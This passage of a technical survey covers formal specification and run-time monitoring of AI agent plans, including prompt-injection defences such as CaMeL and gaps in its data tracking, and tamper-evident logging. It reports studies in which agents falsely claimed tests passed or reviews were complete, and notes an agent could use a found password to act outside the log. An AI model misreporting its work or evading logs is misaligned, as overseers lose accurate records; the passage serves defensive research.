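### Named rules and their conflicts

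DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, gives readable names to common LTLf patterns. `Precedence(b, p)` permits p only after b and is equivalent to `¬p W b`. `Response(p, e)` requires an email at some point after each production migration, and `AtMostOne(p)` permits only one such migration. `AlternatePrecedence(t, p)` requires a new passed test before each migration. The loose version can be written as three `Precedence` rules, `AtLeastOne(e)` and a ban on d. DECLARE can be extended with new templates, so an author who often writes bans can add one for them.

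Named rules are easy to read one at a time, but conflicts between them can be hard to see. Suppose the engineer wants an email to warn the team before the production migration, an email to report afterwards, and no more than one email in total. With e for sending an email and p for the migration, the rules are `Precedence(e, p)`, `Response(p, e)` and `AtMostOne(e)`. Together they make the migration impossible, and Di Ciccio and Montali call p a dead activity. Checking that some trace satisfies the rules would not reveal the problem, because a run that sends one email and never touches production satisfies them all. They test for a dead activity by adding `AtLeastOne(p)`, building the automaton for the whole set and checking whether it still accepts any trace.

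The same reasoning can remove redundant rules. Once the author adds `¬t W s`, which requires the staging migration to precede any test, the loose version no longer needs `¬p W s`, because a passed test must already precede production.

### Preconditions and postconditions

An author can also state what each step needs and what it achieves. *ToolGate* (2026) gives every tool t a contract, written {P} t {Q}. The precondition P must be true of the recorded state before the call, and the postcondition Q must be true of that state and the tool's result afterwards. In the migration plan, the backup's postcondition would be that a usable backup exists. The production migration's precondition would be that such a backup exists and the staging tests have passed. These conditions determine the order, since the production migration can't run until earlier steps have made its precondition true.

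Contracts can catch failures that a rule about order misses. If a cleanup job deletes the backup before the production migration, the trace still satisfies `¬p W b`, but the precondition of p is false. The monitor detects this only if it updates its record of the state when the backup is deleted. Contracts are weaker at enforcing obligations. No later step depends on the email, so the agent could stop after p unless the specification includes a separate completion condition.

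Researchers generated monitors from descriptions like these before today's language-model agents existed. *RVPLAN* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) starts from classical planning models, in which a person describes each action by its preconditions and effects and a search program finds the plan. In the paper's example, a rover crosses a grid to inspect tanks of radioactive material. The tool writes a formula for each action in past-time temporal logic, whose operators refer to earlier events in the trace. For instance, before the rover moves right, the most recent report on the destination cell must be that it is empty, and a similar condition applies to the cell's radiation level.

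The tool has two methods for writing formulas. One writes formulas for the actions of a particular plan, with every variable filled in. The other writes one general formula for each type of action, which works for any plan in the same domain. Both took less than a tenth of a second. The monitor for a particular plan was quicker to build when the plan had up to about 70 actions, but the general monitor checked events faster.

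These monitors test the planner's assumptions, which is narrower than testing conformance. They check preconditions but not effects, and the formulas don't require the rover to take the planned actions or to take them in order. In the migration example, this method would catch Run B only if someone had listed the backup among the preconditions of p.

### Plans written as code

A plan can also be a short program:

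```
backup("customers")
migrate("staging")
if run_tests("staging") == "passed":
    migrate("production")
send_email("team", "Migration summary")
```

If every call returns normally, this program allows only two sequences, b s t p e and b s f e. The email command is outside the conditional, so the team gets a summary even when the tests fail.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls such a program a control-flow plan. For any given tool results, the plan determines which calls happen and in what order. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can't depart from a control-flow plan that comes from the user's instruction and other trusted information.

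CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, works this way to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Nikolaou and colleagues describe its three components. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted material and returns values, such as a name or a date, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the values that come back. These values can determine which branch the program takes, but they can't add a branch or a call.

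CaMeL derives its program from the user's request, and its guarantee covers that program. For plan approval, either the person must approve the program or someone must check it against the approved text. If the privileged model had put the backup last, the interpreter would still carry out Run B.

The data can also be wrong while the control flow stays intact. If the quarantined model reads a test log and wrongly reports a pass, the program takes the production branch as written. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan to find a company report on the web, summarize it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the web page can't add a step, but can put harmful text into the email.

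CaMeL partly addresses this by labelling each value with its sources and permitted readers. Short Python policies check these labels before each call and allow or refuse it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in this tracking. When a program changes a variable inside a conditional that depends on a secret, CaMeL updates the variable's label only if the program takes that branch. If the program takes the other branch, the unchanged variable can reveal the secret without carrying the secret's label. CaMeL also has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound. The gaps allow leaks through calls already in the program, so they don't undermine the claim that data cannot add new calls.

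Python makes programs harder to check in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes this to features such as exceptions, which redirect the program's flow, and code that inspects or changes itself while running. It proposes a dedicated plan language with simple conditionals and loops that have a fixed limit.

*Soteria* uses a dedicated language of this kind. A plan consists of named states, and each transition between states makes at most one tool call. Conditions called guards determine which transition the plan may take. Before any tool runs, the program verifier Dafny checks that every call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. In one example, Dafny rejects a plan that looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within 24 hours, because the plan never checks whether any flight has already been flown.

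The check for getting stuck would help with the migration plan. If an author wrote a guard for passed tests but none for failed ones, the verifier would find a state with no way forward, and the author would have to decide what happens when tests fail.

By default, however, *Soteria* doesn't hold the agent to a verified plan. It shows the model the remaining steps as a flowchart and blocks calls that break a contract or a policy, but the model may otherwise choose different tools. Holding the agent to an approved plan requires the optional strict mode, which permits only the transitions in that plan.

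### Checking a program before any tool runs

CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so they have no natural way to require that an email eventually follow a production migration. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, also checks the whole program before it starts. It translates the program into a finite-state model and passes that to nuXmv, a model checker that explores every path through the model.

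The translation treats calls, branches and loops differently:

- A tool call becomes a state. The transition into it records that the call has happened and whether each argument came from a trusted source.
- A conditional becomes a branching point, a state for each alternative and a point where the paths meet again.
- A loop becomes an entry, a body and an exit, with a free choice at each turn between another round and leaving.

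The model omits the conditions that control branches and loops, so nuXmv considers both sides of every conditional. The rules use CTL, a temporal logic for branching paths, in which AG means "in every state on every path". The backup rule becomes `AG(call_p → b_called)`, and the migration program satisfies it on both branches. CaMeLoT can also establish that the tests ran before production, but not that they passed, because the result appears only in the omitted condition. *Soteria*'s verifier could prove that they passed, since it carries each branch condition forward as a known fact. In CaMeLoT, a monitor would have to check that rule at run time.

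If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a counterexample, which is a path through the model that breaks the rule. For a program that followed Run B, the path would go through the staging migration and the tests to production, with `b_called` still false. CaMeLoT translates the path into ordinary language and prompts the privileged model to repair the program. It then checks the new version, and repeats the process until the program passes or the limit on attempts is reached.

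In an approval workflow, the model should make this repair before the engineer sees the plan, because the engineer has not consented to a program the model rewrote later. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also separates CaMeLoT's check of the initial plan from authorizing changes during execution.

Nikolaou and colleagues first compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, and there were no attacks. Twenty-two programs failed to do the task under either system. Of the other 75, both systems passed 42 and blocked 17, CaMeLoT alone passed nine, and CaMeL alone passed seven. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies before the run. Most of the others depended on facts available only during the run,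 such as who can read a shared file. The policies concern the origin of data, so the comparison provides little evidence about checking the order of actions.

A second experiment tested rules about the order of actions and about actions that must be completed. The researchers wrote seven unsafe variants of a security analyst's plan, including one that isolated a computer from the network before confirming that it was the right one, and another that opened an incident ticket and never closed it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what kinds of rules the notation can express but doesn't estimate a detection rate. In a third experiment, CaMeLoT took its rules from written prompts and policies, then blocked 20 faulty plans and accepted 20 correct ones. These plans were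 handwritten too, and plans written by a model may contain less obvious faults.

CaMeLoT can also reject a safe plan, especially one with a loop. Suppose the migration changes three tables, and the program backs them up in a loop before it changes production. The loop always runs three times, but the model also includes a path that skips it. On that path, production changes while `b_called` is false, so the backup rule fails. The model also includes a path that never leaves the loop, so a rule that the email must eventually go out would fail unless the model checker assumes that loops end.

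The researchers accept these false alarms because a model that includes every possible number of rounds also includes any forbidden order that arises only after several of them. They expect a false alarm to take one round of repair in many cases, and here the AI model could write the three backups as separate commands. Separate commands would also allow a stricter rule. In the loop, `b_called` becomes true after the first backup, so the original rule doesn't check whether the agent backed up the other two tables.

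## Where plans in ordinary language resist formalization

The person who wrote the loose version of the migration plan had to decide what each line meant. A program that writes the specification from the plan's text has to make those decisions itself. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into lifting, translation and grounding. The table applies them to the sentence "Do not run the production migration before backing up the customer table."

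| Job | What it does | Result |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Lifting | Finds the phrases that name actions or conditions and replaces them with placeholders | "Do not prop1 before prop2" |
| Translation | Turns the remaining sentence into logic | `¬prop1 W prop2` |
| Grounding | Ties each placeholder to a definite tool, argument or observable condition | prop1 is a call to the migration tool with production as its target; prop2 is a call to the backup tool with the customer table as its argument |

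A grounding error is easy to miss because the formula still looks right even if, for example, prop2 stands for a backup of the wrong table. Grounding also needs information that the sentence doesn't contain. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses the example of a sensor that must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle. A translator can't write the correct formula for this requirement without a description of what each available symbol stands for.

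### Grounding short sentences

Many translation tests use placeholders throughout, so their scores don't measure grounding. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) still does this, to measure whether a model captures the logic of a sentence independently of any setting.

English and colleagues built a benchmark, VLTL-Bench, that includes grounding. They took 36 sentence-formula pairs from an earlier benchmark, wrote seven more, and turned them all into templates. A program fills each template with actions and objects from a simulated warehouse, a set of traffic lights or a search-and-rescue mission. It varies the wording, so a wine glass in the warehouse can appear as "the glass for alcoholic beverage". Each item has one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

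NL2TL, a system from 2023, got the logic right in every item when the researchers supplied the correct placeholders. It has no grounding component, so they added a GPT model for grounding, and accuracy on the whole task fell to between 46% and 60%. The 46% of final formulas counted as correct for warehouse sentences is hard to interpret, because the best grounding method identified every phrase correctly in only 13% of those sentences. One of the two scores is probably too strict or too lenient.

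*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, treats grounding as a multiple-choice question. A trained classifier first picks one of the four to seven actions available in a setting, then picks each argument from the names of the right type. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas and includes Lang2LTL, an earlier system that does its own grounding by looking for names with a similar meaning.

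| System | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| NL2TL, correct placeholders supplied | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NL2TL, whole task | 54 | 60 | 46 |
| Lang2LTL, whole task | 59 | 74 | 39 |
| GinSign, whole task | 93 | 98 | 95 |

GinSign needs a closed list of names, and it does less well on names that were not in its training data. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false and missed matches, was 67% on the warehouse items that the researchers had withheld. An agent's tool definitions supply a closed list for "back up" and "run the migration", but "the team" has no entry unless the company provides one.

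### Getting the logic of long sentences right

Models can find the conditions in long technical sentences but often get the logic wrong. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that tracks the Sun and one that manages the thrusters. GPT-4o found 98.5% of the relevant conditions but wrote correct formulas for only 49 of the requirements (43.8%). The requirements were almost three times as long as the sentences in academic benchmarks, and 63% had at least two layers of nested logic, compared with 10% of the benchmark sentences.

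One requirement was that the spacecraft average the angles from two navigation modules "unless" it switched to a single module or the GPS signal returned. Here, "unless" means that the averaging continues until one of those events occurs. GPT-4o left out the "until" and instead made the absence of both events a condition for averaging.

Ma and colleagues raised accuracy from 65.2% to 88.4% by having the model first break each requirement into a tree of conditions, time scopes and relations, which fixed rules then convert into a formula. They attribute the 13 remaining errors to ambiguity or missing context in the requirements. They had excluded any requirement with an exact deadline, such as a response within five seconds, because plain LTL can't express it. A plan that allows 30 minutes for the production migration would need a different notation for that clause.

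The two benchmarks therefore test different skills. VLTL-Bench has simple logic but unfamiliar names, while the spacecraft requirements have complex logic and names that are easy to find. The migration plan is closer to VLTL-Bench because its logic is short, but phrases such as "the tests" and "a summary" are hard to define precisely.

More recent models are much better at both, but nested logic is still difficult for them. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models once on each of three sets of robot instructions.

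| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Commands to a mine rover, with a fixed list of 36 conditions | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Commands whose places and objects the system doesn't know in advance | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Sentences with nested temporal logic | 74.0% | 73.3% |

A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula, so some translations marked wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

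### Sentences that still fail

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times each, then checked all 450 formulas by hand. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were right between 63% and 83% of the time.

One of the two short requirements that caused the most trouble permitted manual override of a system except under two named conditions. Only 17% of the formulas for it were correct, and four of the six models never got it right in five attempts. A typical formula required that override be permitted when neither condition applied but did not restrict what happened when either did, so it accepted overrides that the requirement forbade.

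The other requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while other users could only listen. Models often wrote a rule for the speaker or the listeners but not both, and 27% of the formulas were correct. A plan for several agents could easily contain the same pattern, such as when only one of them may write to production. But every model correctly translated a much longer requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened, because its wording followed the structure of the logic.

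Other sentences have more than one defensible translation. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean a grant in the same step, in the next one, or at any later time. Their system helps small models write formulas by showing them similar sentences with translations and restricting their output to valid LTL. On 36 difficult sentences, with no near-duplicates among the examples, 50% of its formulas matched the expert's reading. The figure rose to 64% when the researchers also counted other plausible readings as correct.

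A formula with valid syntax often has the wrong meaning. In a separate test with the small model Mistral-7B, LTLGuard's full version produced a valid formula for 93% of sentences but a correct one for only 39%.

### Seven difficulties in plans

Some plans don't contain the information that a specification needs, so better translation can't solve every problem. The table sorts the difficulties by what would resolve them.

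| Difficulty | Example | What would resolve it |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Ambiguous order | A numbered list whose first two steps might be interchangeable | Clarification |
| A condition that needs judgment | "If the results look fine, run it on production" | Clarification in part; judgment at run time for the rest |
| Unstated steps | The plan doesn't mention pausing jobs that write to the customer table | Clarification for foreseeable steps; judgment at run time for others |
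| Vague scope | "Clean up old files" | Clarification, then a vocabulary with folders and dates |
| A purpose in place of an action | "Keep the shop usable during the migration" | More observation, and judgment at run time |
| An exception | "Run it on production, except during the nightly export" | More observation, and a check of the logic |
| A prohibited effect that many tools can produce | "Do not delete customer records" | A better vocabulary and more observation |

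The engineer can settle an ambiguous order of steps in one sentence, and can do the same for loose timing. Ma and colleagues' system translated an instruction to act "as soon as possible" as "eventually", although the engineers meant the next step. In a trace of tool calls, "next" might be too strict, since it would forbid even a harmless lookup in between.

**Conditions that need judgment.** "Look fine" might mean that no test failed and the migration finished within ten minutes, which a monitor can check. It might also mean that the converted addresses still make sense, which someone has to judge. The specification can still require that judgment. If j stands for a recorded favourable judgment from a person or a model judge, `¬p W j` forbids the agent from changing production until j holds.

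Asking questions before approval can reveal some steps the plan leaves out, such as pausing the jobs that write to the customer table. No list of questions will cover everything the agent might encounter, so the agent still needs the default described earlier, which is to refer unlisted actions with side effects to the engineer.

**Vague scope.** "Old files" becomes checkable once the engineer names a folder and an age, provided the monitor's rules can refer to file paths and modification dates. The agent could also list the files for the engineer to approve. Letting a model guess the limits is risky. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) asked three open-weight models to interpret 55 synthetic requests. The models identified the kind of action in 73–85% of cases, but the exact resources in only 18–58%.

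A plan may state a purpose, such as keeping an online shop usable during a migration, that no single tool call corresponds to. A monitor could track the share of page requests that fail and stop the migration when that share passes a threshold. But pages might load normally while customers cannot pay, so a measurement like this can replace only part of the judgment about whether the shop is usable.

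**Exceptions.** The monitor needs data on whether the export is running, which the agent's trace may not include. If x means that the export is running and p means that the agent changes production, the rule is `G(x → ¬p)`. A translator that repeated the mistake in Newcomb and Ochoa's study would write a formula that covers only the times when no export is running. Testing the formula on a run that changes production during an export would reveal the error.

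**Prohibited effects.** `G ¬d` catches only calls classified as d in the vocabulary. An agent might delete records with a dedicated tool, a shell command or a database script, or by restoring an old backup over newer data. The vocabulary can include the known routes, but a general-purpose shell allows too many to list. Giving the agent a database account without delete permission would block most of them. Counting the records before and after each step would reveal a loss, but only after it had happened.

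### Clarification and checking

User corrections can make translations much more accurate. Andresel and colleagues cite results for nl2spec, a system that translates a sentence fragment by fragment and lets the user correct each one. With OpenAI's old Codex model, accuracy on the same 36 difficult sentences was 44% without corrections, or 58% with better examples in the prompt. User corrections raised it to 86%. With GPT-3.5, accuracy reached only 58% even after corrections. The method relies on users who can recognize a wrong fragment.

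A program also needs a rule for when to ask for clarification. It could translate a sentence several times and ask whenever the formulas disagree, but it should compare their meaning, not their text. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model on a single attempt but the least consistent across attempts, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways. Agreement doesn't prove that a translation is right, since the models tended to mistranslate the exception in the same way.

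Another check is to translate the formula back into words, a task that *NeuroNL2LTL* also covers. The translation should use only the formula and the tool definitions. Newcomb and Ochoa asked each model to explain a formula in the same response that produced it, so an explanation could repeat the model's misreading of the requirement. The wording of the symbols also matters. The engineer will see nothing wrong if the program renders `G ¬d` as "the agent never deletes customer records", whereas the rendering "the agent never calls the delete_record tool" shows that the agent could still delete records in other ways.

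Example runs let the engineer judge a specification without reading any logic. Given two candidate formulas φ and ψ, a program can search for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, which is a trace that satisfies `(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)`. Run C is such a trace for the strict and loose versions of the migration plan, and the engineer only has to say whether it would be acceptable. Andresel and colleagues describe LLMon, a 2025 system that uses these distinguishing traces. The search can't reveal an error that both candidates share.

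VLTL-Bench suggests that the engineer should see bad traces as well as good ones. Depending on the setting, 71–80% of NL2TL's formulas accepted the good trace and 75–81% rejected the bad one, but only 46–61% did both. The benchmark's designers based each pair of traces on the correct formula. In practice, a person or a program has to come up with a bad trace that exposes an incorrect formula.

Contradictions between rules can also expose a translation mistake without extra work for the user. In one test, LTLGuard mistranslated "no request shall be granted" as a rule that no request is ever made. Another requirement stated that some request would be made, so the consistency checker reported a conflict. The checker catches such a mistake only when another rule happens to contradict it.

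### Restricted templates

Templates reduce the number of ways a translation can go wrong. Schön and colleagues built a small classifier that answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and, if so, which one. Ordinary code then assembles the formula from the answers. The classifier translated 95.4% of the mine rover's commands correctly, nearly as many as the two large models did.

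Schön and colleagues prove that a translator's accuracy can't exceed the share of intended formulas it can express, which for a template system means the formulas its templates cover. Their templates covered 674 of the 678 formulas in one benchmark, but coverage can be far lower on varied text. NL2LTL, a 2023 system that matches sentences to patterns such as DECLARE templates, correctly translated one of the 36 difficult sentences, according to results that Andresel and colleagues cite. A translator that must always choose a template will return a formula even when no template fits the sentence. For plan approval, the templates should therefore include a "none of these" option that passes the clause to a person.

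### Model judges for the remaining clauses

Some clauses will have no adequate formula, so a model judge or a person has to decide whether the agent has met them. A judge is likely to be more reliable on a narrow question, such as "Do these 20 converted addresses match the originals?", than on a broad one, such as "Did the agent follow the plan?" The human raters discussed earlier were similarly more consistent about single actions than about whole runs.

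Like a monitor, the judge should work from the tool results, not the agent's account of them. It should also be able to report that the evidence is unclear, which sends the question to the engineer. Because tool results may contain text from an attacker, a favourable verdict should never override a formal rule. For example, a judge could decide whether the addresses look right, but it could not waive the backup requirement.

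### Approving the prose or the formal version

If the engineer approves a plan in prose and the monitor enforces a translation of it, a mistake in the translation makes the monitor enforce something nobody approved. One solution is for the engineer to approve the structured version itself, which could be a table of required steps, their order, limits and prohibitions, with a few examples of accepted and rejected runs. The prose then serves as an explanation.

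This solution works only if the person understands the structured version. Someone who reads the prose carefully but skims the table has formally approved rules without understanding them. There is little evidence on whether people would notice errors. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend written explanations and a tool that draws formulas as timelines, but they didn't test either with users. Ma and colleagues displayed their trees as diagrams, and engineers corrected all 13 wrong formulas within ten minutes, but the researchers had already identified the errors by comparison with reference formulas.

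The alternative is to treat the translation as a fallible aid. The prose remains the agreement, an alarm prompts a question to the engineer, and the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the agent followed the plan. This is easier for the reader but gives weaker protection, because a rule that is too loose lets Run B go ahead. A rule that is too strict only makes the engineer answer an unnecessary question. An unchecked translation should therefore only restrict what the agent may already do, not give it new permissions.

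The two approaches can be combined. For the migration plan, the engineer could approve formal rules for the backup, the tests and the ban on deletion, where a mistake could do serious damage. A judge could check the summary email against the prose.

### Intent certificates

In Zhu and Wang's design, an interpretation of a request may only narrow permissions. Software derives an intent certificate from the user's own message, ignoring any instructions in attachments, web pages or tool results. The certificate lists the permitted and forbidden kinds of action, the resources they may touch, the largest permitted effect, a confidence level and an expiry time. A gateway between the agent and its tools hides any tool that the certificate doesn't cover and checks the arguments and expected effect of each call.

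An ambiguous request can't authorize immediate execution. The gateway prompts the user for clarification, offers a minimal set of tools or holds the action as a draft for review. It also splits requests whose details depend on a later choice. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user approves, the first certificate covers only reading. The gateway issues a second certificate, for deletion, once the user has chosen a record.

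Even a badly wrong certificate can't give the agent more than its standing permissions. Keeping the agent within the user's actual request is harder because it requires an accurate certificate and a reliable upper limit on what each tool call can do.

Zhu and Wang tested the design with three open-weight models, which wrote the certificates and chose the tool calls for synthetic tasks. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway executed no unsafe action but accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request. Twenty-four of these drafts would have created a record with a larger amount than the user had specified. The system also completed none of the 108 harmless trials without review, which makes the absence of unsafe executions less impressive. Thirty-six of the harmless trials produced a draft for someone to approve. The researchers calculated that stricter checks on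 the certificates' limits would have stopped all 40 unsafe drafts but cut the share of harmless trials that reached a draft from 33% to 14%.

Like OpenAI's semi-structured record, a certificate has no field for the order of actions, so a single certificate for the whole migration plan would allow Run B. Separate certificates for each step could prevent Run B if the gateway issued the production certificate only after the backup had finished and the staging tests had passed.

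## Recording a run and comparing it with the plan afterwards

The verdict on a finished run depends on how accurately the trace records it. Agents usually end a task with a written summary of what they did, which is easy to read but unreliable as a record.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with logs of the agents' tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. Any short summary leaves out most actions, and few readers need to know about every file the agent opened.

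A more serious problem for plan checking is that the further agents departed from the plan, the more their summaries resembled it (the correlation was 0.55). When agents did what they had planned, their summaries tended to match the log more closely than the plan. A conformance check that relied on summaries would therefore tend to understate deviations most in the runs that had the most of them. The measure is coarse, since it reduces each claim to one of six types of action, but adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and summary barely changed the result.

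Some summaries also described work that never happened. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files. In the migration example, a trace based on that summary would contain a t for tests that never ran.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models long but feasible file-review tasks. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't look at every file it was supposed to review. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final response claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

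### What to log

A more reliable place to record a run is the tool boundary, where the software around the model passes a call to a tool and receives the result. The agent doesn't write these entries and can't change them without write access to the log. The table lists what the migration check needs.

| What to record | Why the check needs it |
| :-- | :-- |
| Run identifier and plan version | To compare the run with the right plan |
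| Time and position in the sequence | To tell whether the backup came before the production migration |
| Tool name and arguments | To tell staging from production, and the customer table from other tables |
| Result | To tell passed tests (t) from failed ones (f) |
| Errors and blocked calls | To avoid counting a failed backup as b, and to keep evidence of an attempted deletion |
| The agent that made the call | To include work by sub-agents |
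| The engineer's messages and approvals | To know when a change to the plan took effect |

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a log format for agents that covers much of this list. It has separate events for the user's prompt, the start and end of an agent's work, each call to the language model, each tool call and each handover to another agent. The format follows XES, a standard for event logs, so existing analysis software can read it. Most of its agent-specific fields also match the conventions of OpenTelemetry, a standard for tracing what software does. Companies have begun to adopt OpenTelemetry for agents, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

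The record of a run needs the result of each tool call, because the call itself shows only what the agent attempted. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered only if a tool's output contained at least one line unique to that file; a command that named the file was not enough. Similarly, b should enter the trace only when the backup tool reports success. Failed calls need their own entries because an agent may carry on as if they had worked. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes agents that assert values their tools did not return.

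Sub-agents can leave gaps in the record. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the sub-agents' logs and add them to the main one, because each coding tool stored them differently. Recorders may also miss some events. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a recorder on ten scenarios. It captured every expected model call and every expected tool call over MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. But it captured only about 65% of all the evidence the scenarios called for, because it didn't yet support some kinds of event.

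### Assigning tool calls to plan steps

The log contains tool calls, while the specification represents steps with letters such as b and p. A rule called a mapping assigns the calls to the steps.

One step may take several calls. In general, the mapping should count a protective step once it is complete and a risky step as soon as it begins. A backup, for example, might involve exporting the table, copying the file to safe storage and verifying the copy. The mapping should produce b only after the last of these calls succeeds. For the production migration, it should produce p at the first call that changes anything, because even a half-finished migration can damage data.

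A single call may also perform several steps. The shell command `backup customers; migrate production` makes a backup and then changes production. With a semicolon, the shell runs the second command even if the first fails, so this call should be mapped to b followed by p only if there is evidence that the backup succeeded. With `&&` instead of the semicolon, the migration would run only after a successful backup.

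If the command launches a script, the command's text may not show any of the script's steps. *AgentSight* (2025) records agents at a lower level using eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. It observes the agent's system calls and reads its encrypted network traffic, which could show that a script had contacted the production database. But system calls correspond much less directly to plan steps than tool calls do, so matching this data to the plan requires a more elaborate mapping.

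The categories also have to be fine enough to tell the plan's steps apart. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used six: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate and other. In the session with the false claim about tests, searching the test files and running them both fell under "execute". In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used the tool's name where there was one, which gives finer categories. Even tool names would merge s and p in the migration plan, since both call the same tool with different arguments.

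### Testing the mapping against human labels

To test a mapping, people label a sample of calls without seeing the program's labels, and then compare the two sets. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on 320 actions and found near-perfect agreement. The same method works for any step in which a program or model interprets a record.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used it to check two steps they had given to a language model. One was extracting the planned actions from an agent's prose. A person rejected 33 of the 171 actions the model extracted, and the F1 score was 0.81, above the threshold of 0.75 the researchers had set beforehand.

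The other step, deciding whether the log supported a claim in the summary, failed its test. The model and the person agreed on 55 of 99 claims, or 55.6%. The model had accepted 66 claims and the person 36, and two raters who accepted claims at those rates at random would agree 45.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was therefore low:

`kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185`

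In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model found support for a claim and the person found none. The researchers drew no conclusions from the measure that depended on the model's judgments. A mapping with the same bias would count steps the agent never took, so the conformance check would miss deviations.

A random sample can also miss the calls that matter most. Only 0.3% of the 355,942 tool calls in their collection matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions. A random sample of 320 calls would contain about one such call, so a mapping could get every irreversible call wrong and still agree almost perfectly with the human labels. A test for the migration plan should therefore include extra examples of deletions and changes to production, and report errors separately for each step.

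Visual tools can help people find mistakes. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns traces from several agent frameworks into graphs labelled by phase, and a reviewer can open any node to see the action and its result.

### Making the record hard to alter

An administrator can usually change an ordinary log without anyone noticing. Seyedkazemi Ardebili surveyed the documentation of eleven commercial and open-source tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that offered cryptographic protection against changes to stored traces.

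Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a system whose records reveal tampering. It separates four roles:

- The planner, which can be a language model, proposes actions.
- The gateway allows or denies each action under a contract that sets out the permitted capabilities, the policy and the period of validity.
- The effector carries out allowed actions and is the only part with the credentials to make lasting changes.
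- The recorder signs each event and adds it to the log.

Each event contains hashes of the call's input and of the change it makes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The event also contains the hash of the event before it, which links the events into a chain. If someone edited the log of Run B to move the backup ahead of the production migration, the hashes would no longer match. The editor could calculate new ones, but could not sign the altered events without the recorder's key.

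To address missing events, the design also requires the effector to receive a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before making a lasting change. No change can then take effect without a record, as long as only the effector's credentials work. If the agent finds a production password in a configuration file, for example, it can make changes that never appear in the log. Because the record comes before the change, the log also needs a later entry to show whether the change succeeded.

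After the run, a validator checks five conditions:

- The gateway authorized the run under a valid contract.
- The gateway allowed every action that had an effect, and the action stayed within the permitted scope.
- No effect followed a denial.
- The hashes, signatures and order of events are intact.
- The inputs saved for replaying the run match their hashes.

If all five hold, the system can issue a signed certificate. In tests with 10,000 trials of each attack, the validator rejected every trace in which an action had bypassed the gateway or someone had altered, reordered or deleted events. It accepted every unmodified trace. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that these results follow from the design, so they show that the mechanism works but not that it would resist an attacker who had obtained a signing key. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. A compressed log of eight events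 took 1.1 KB, but the saved tool responses could take 10 to 100 times as much space.

A certificate doesn't establish that the agent followed the plan. The contract has no field for the order of steps, so Run B could receive a certificate unless the gateway's policy happened to check for a backup. The certificate makes the trace more trustworthy, but the trace still has to be compared with the plan separately.

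Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that signatures can't protect against the person who controls the key, who can sign a false record that no later check would detect. The key should be out of reach of the agent and, ideally, of the team being audited. Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, because arguments and results can contain passwords or customer data. NovaFabric removes secrets and adds a signed statement that it has done so. After its rules were fixed, it removed all 14 types of planted credential in a test and left nine harmless lookalikes in place.

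### Token replay

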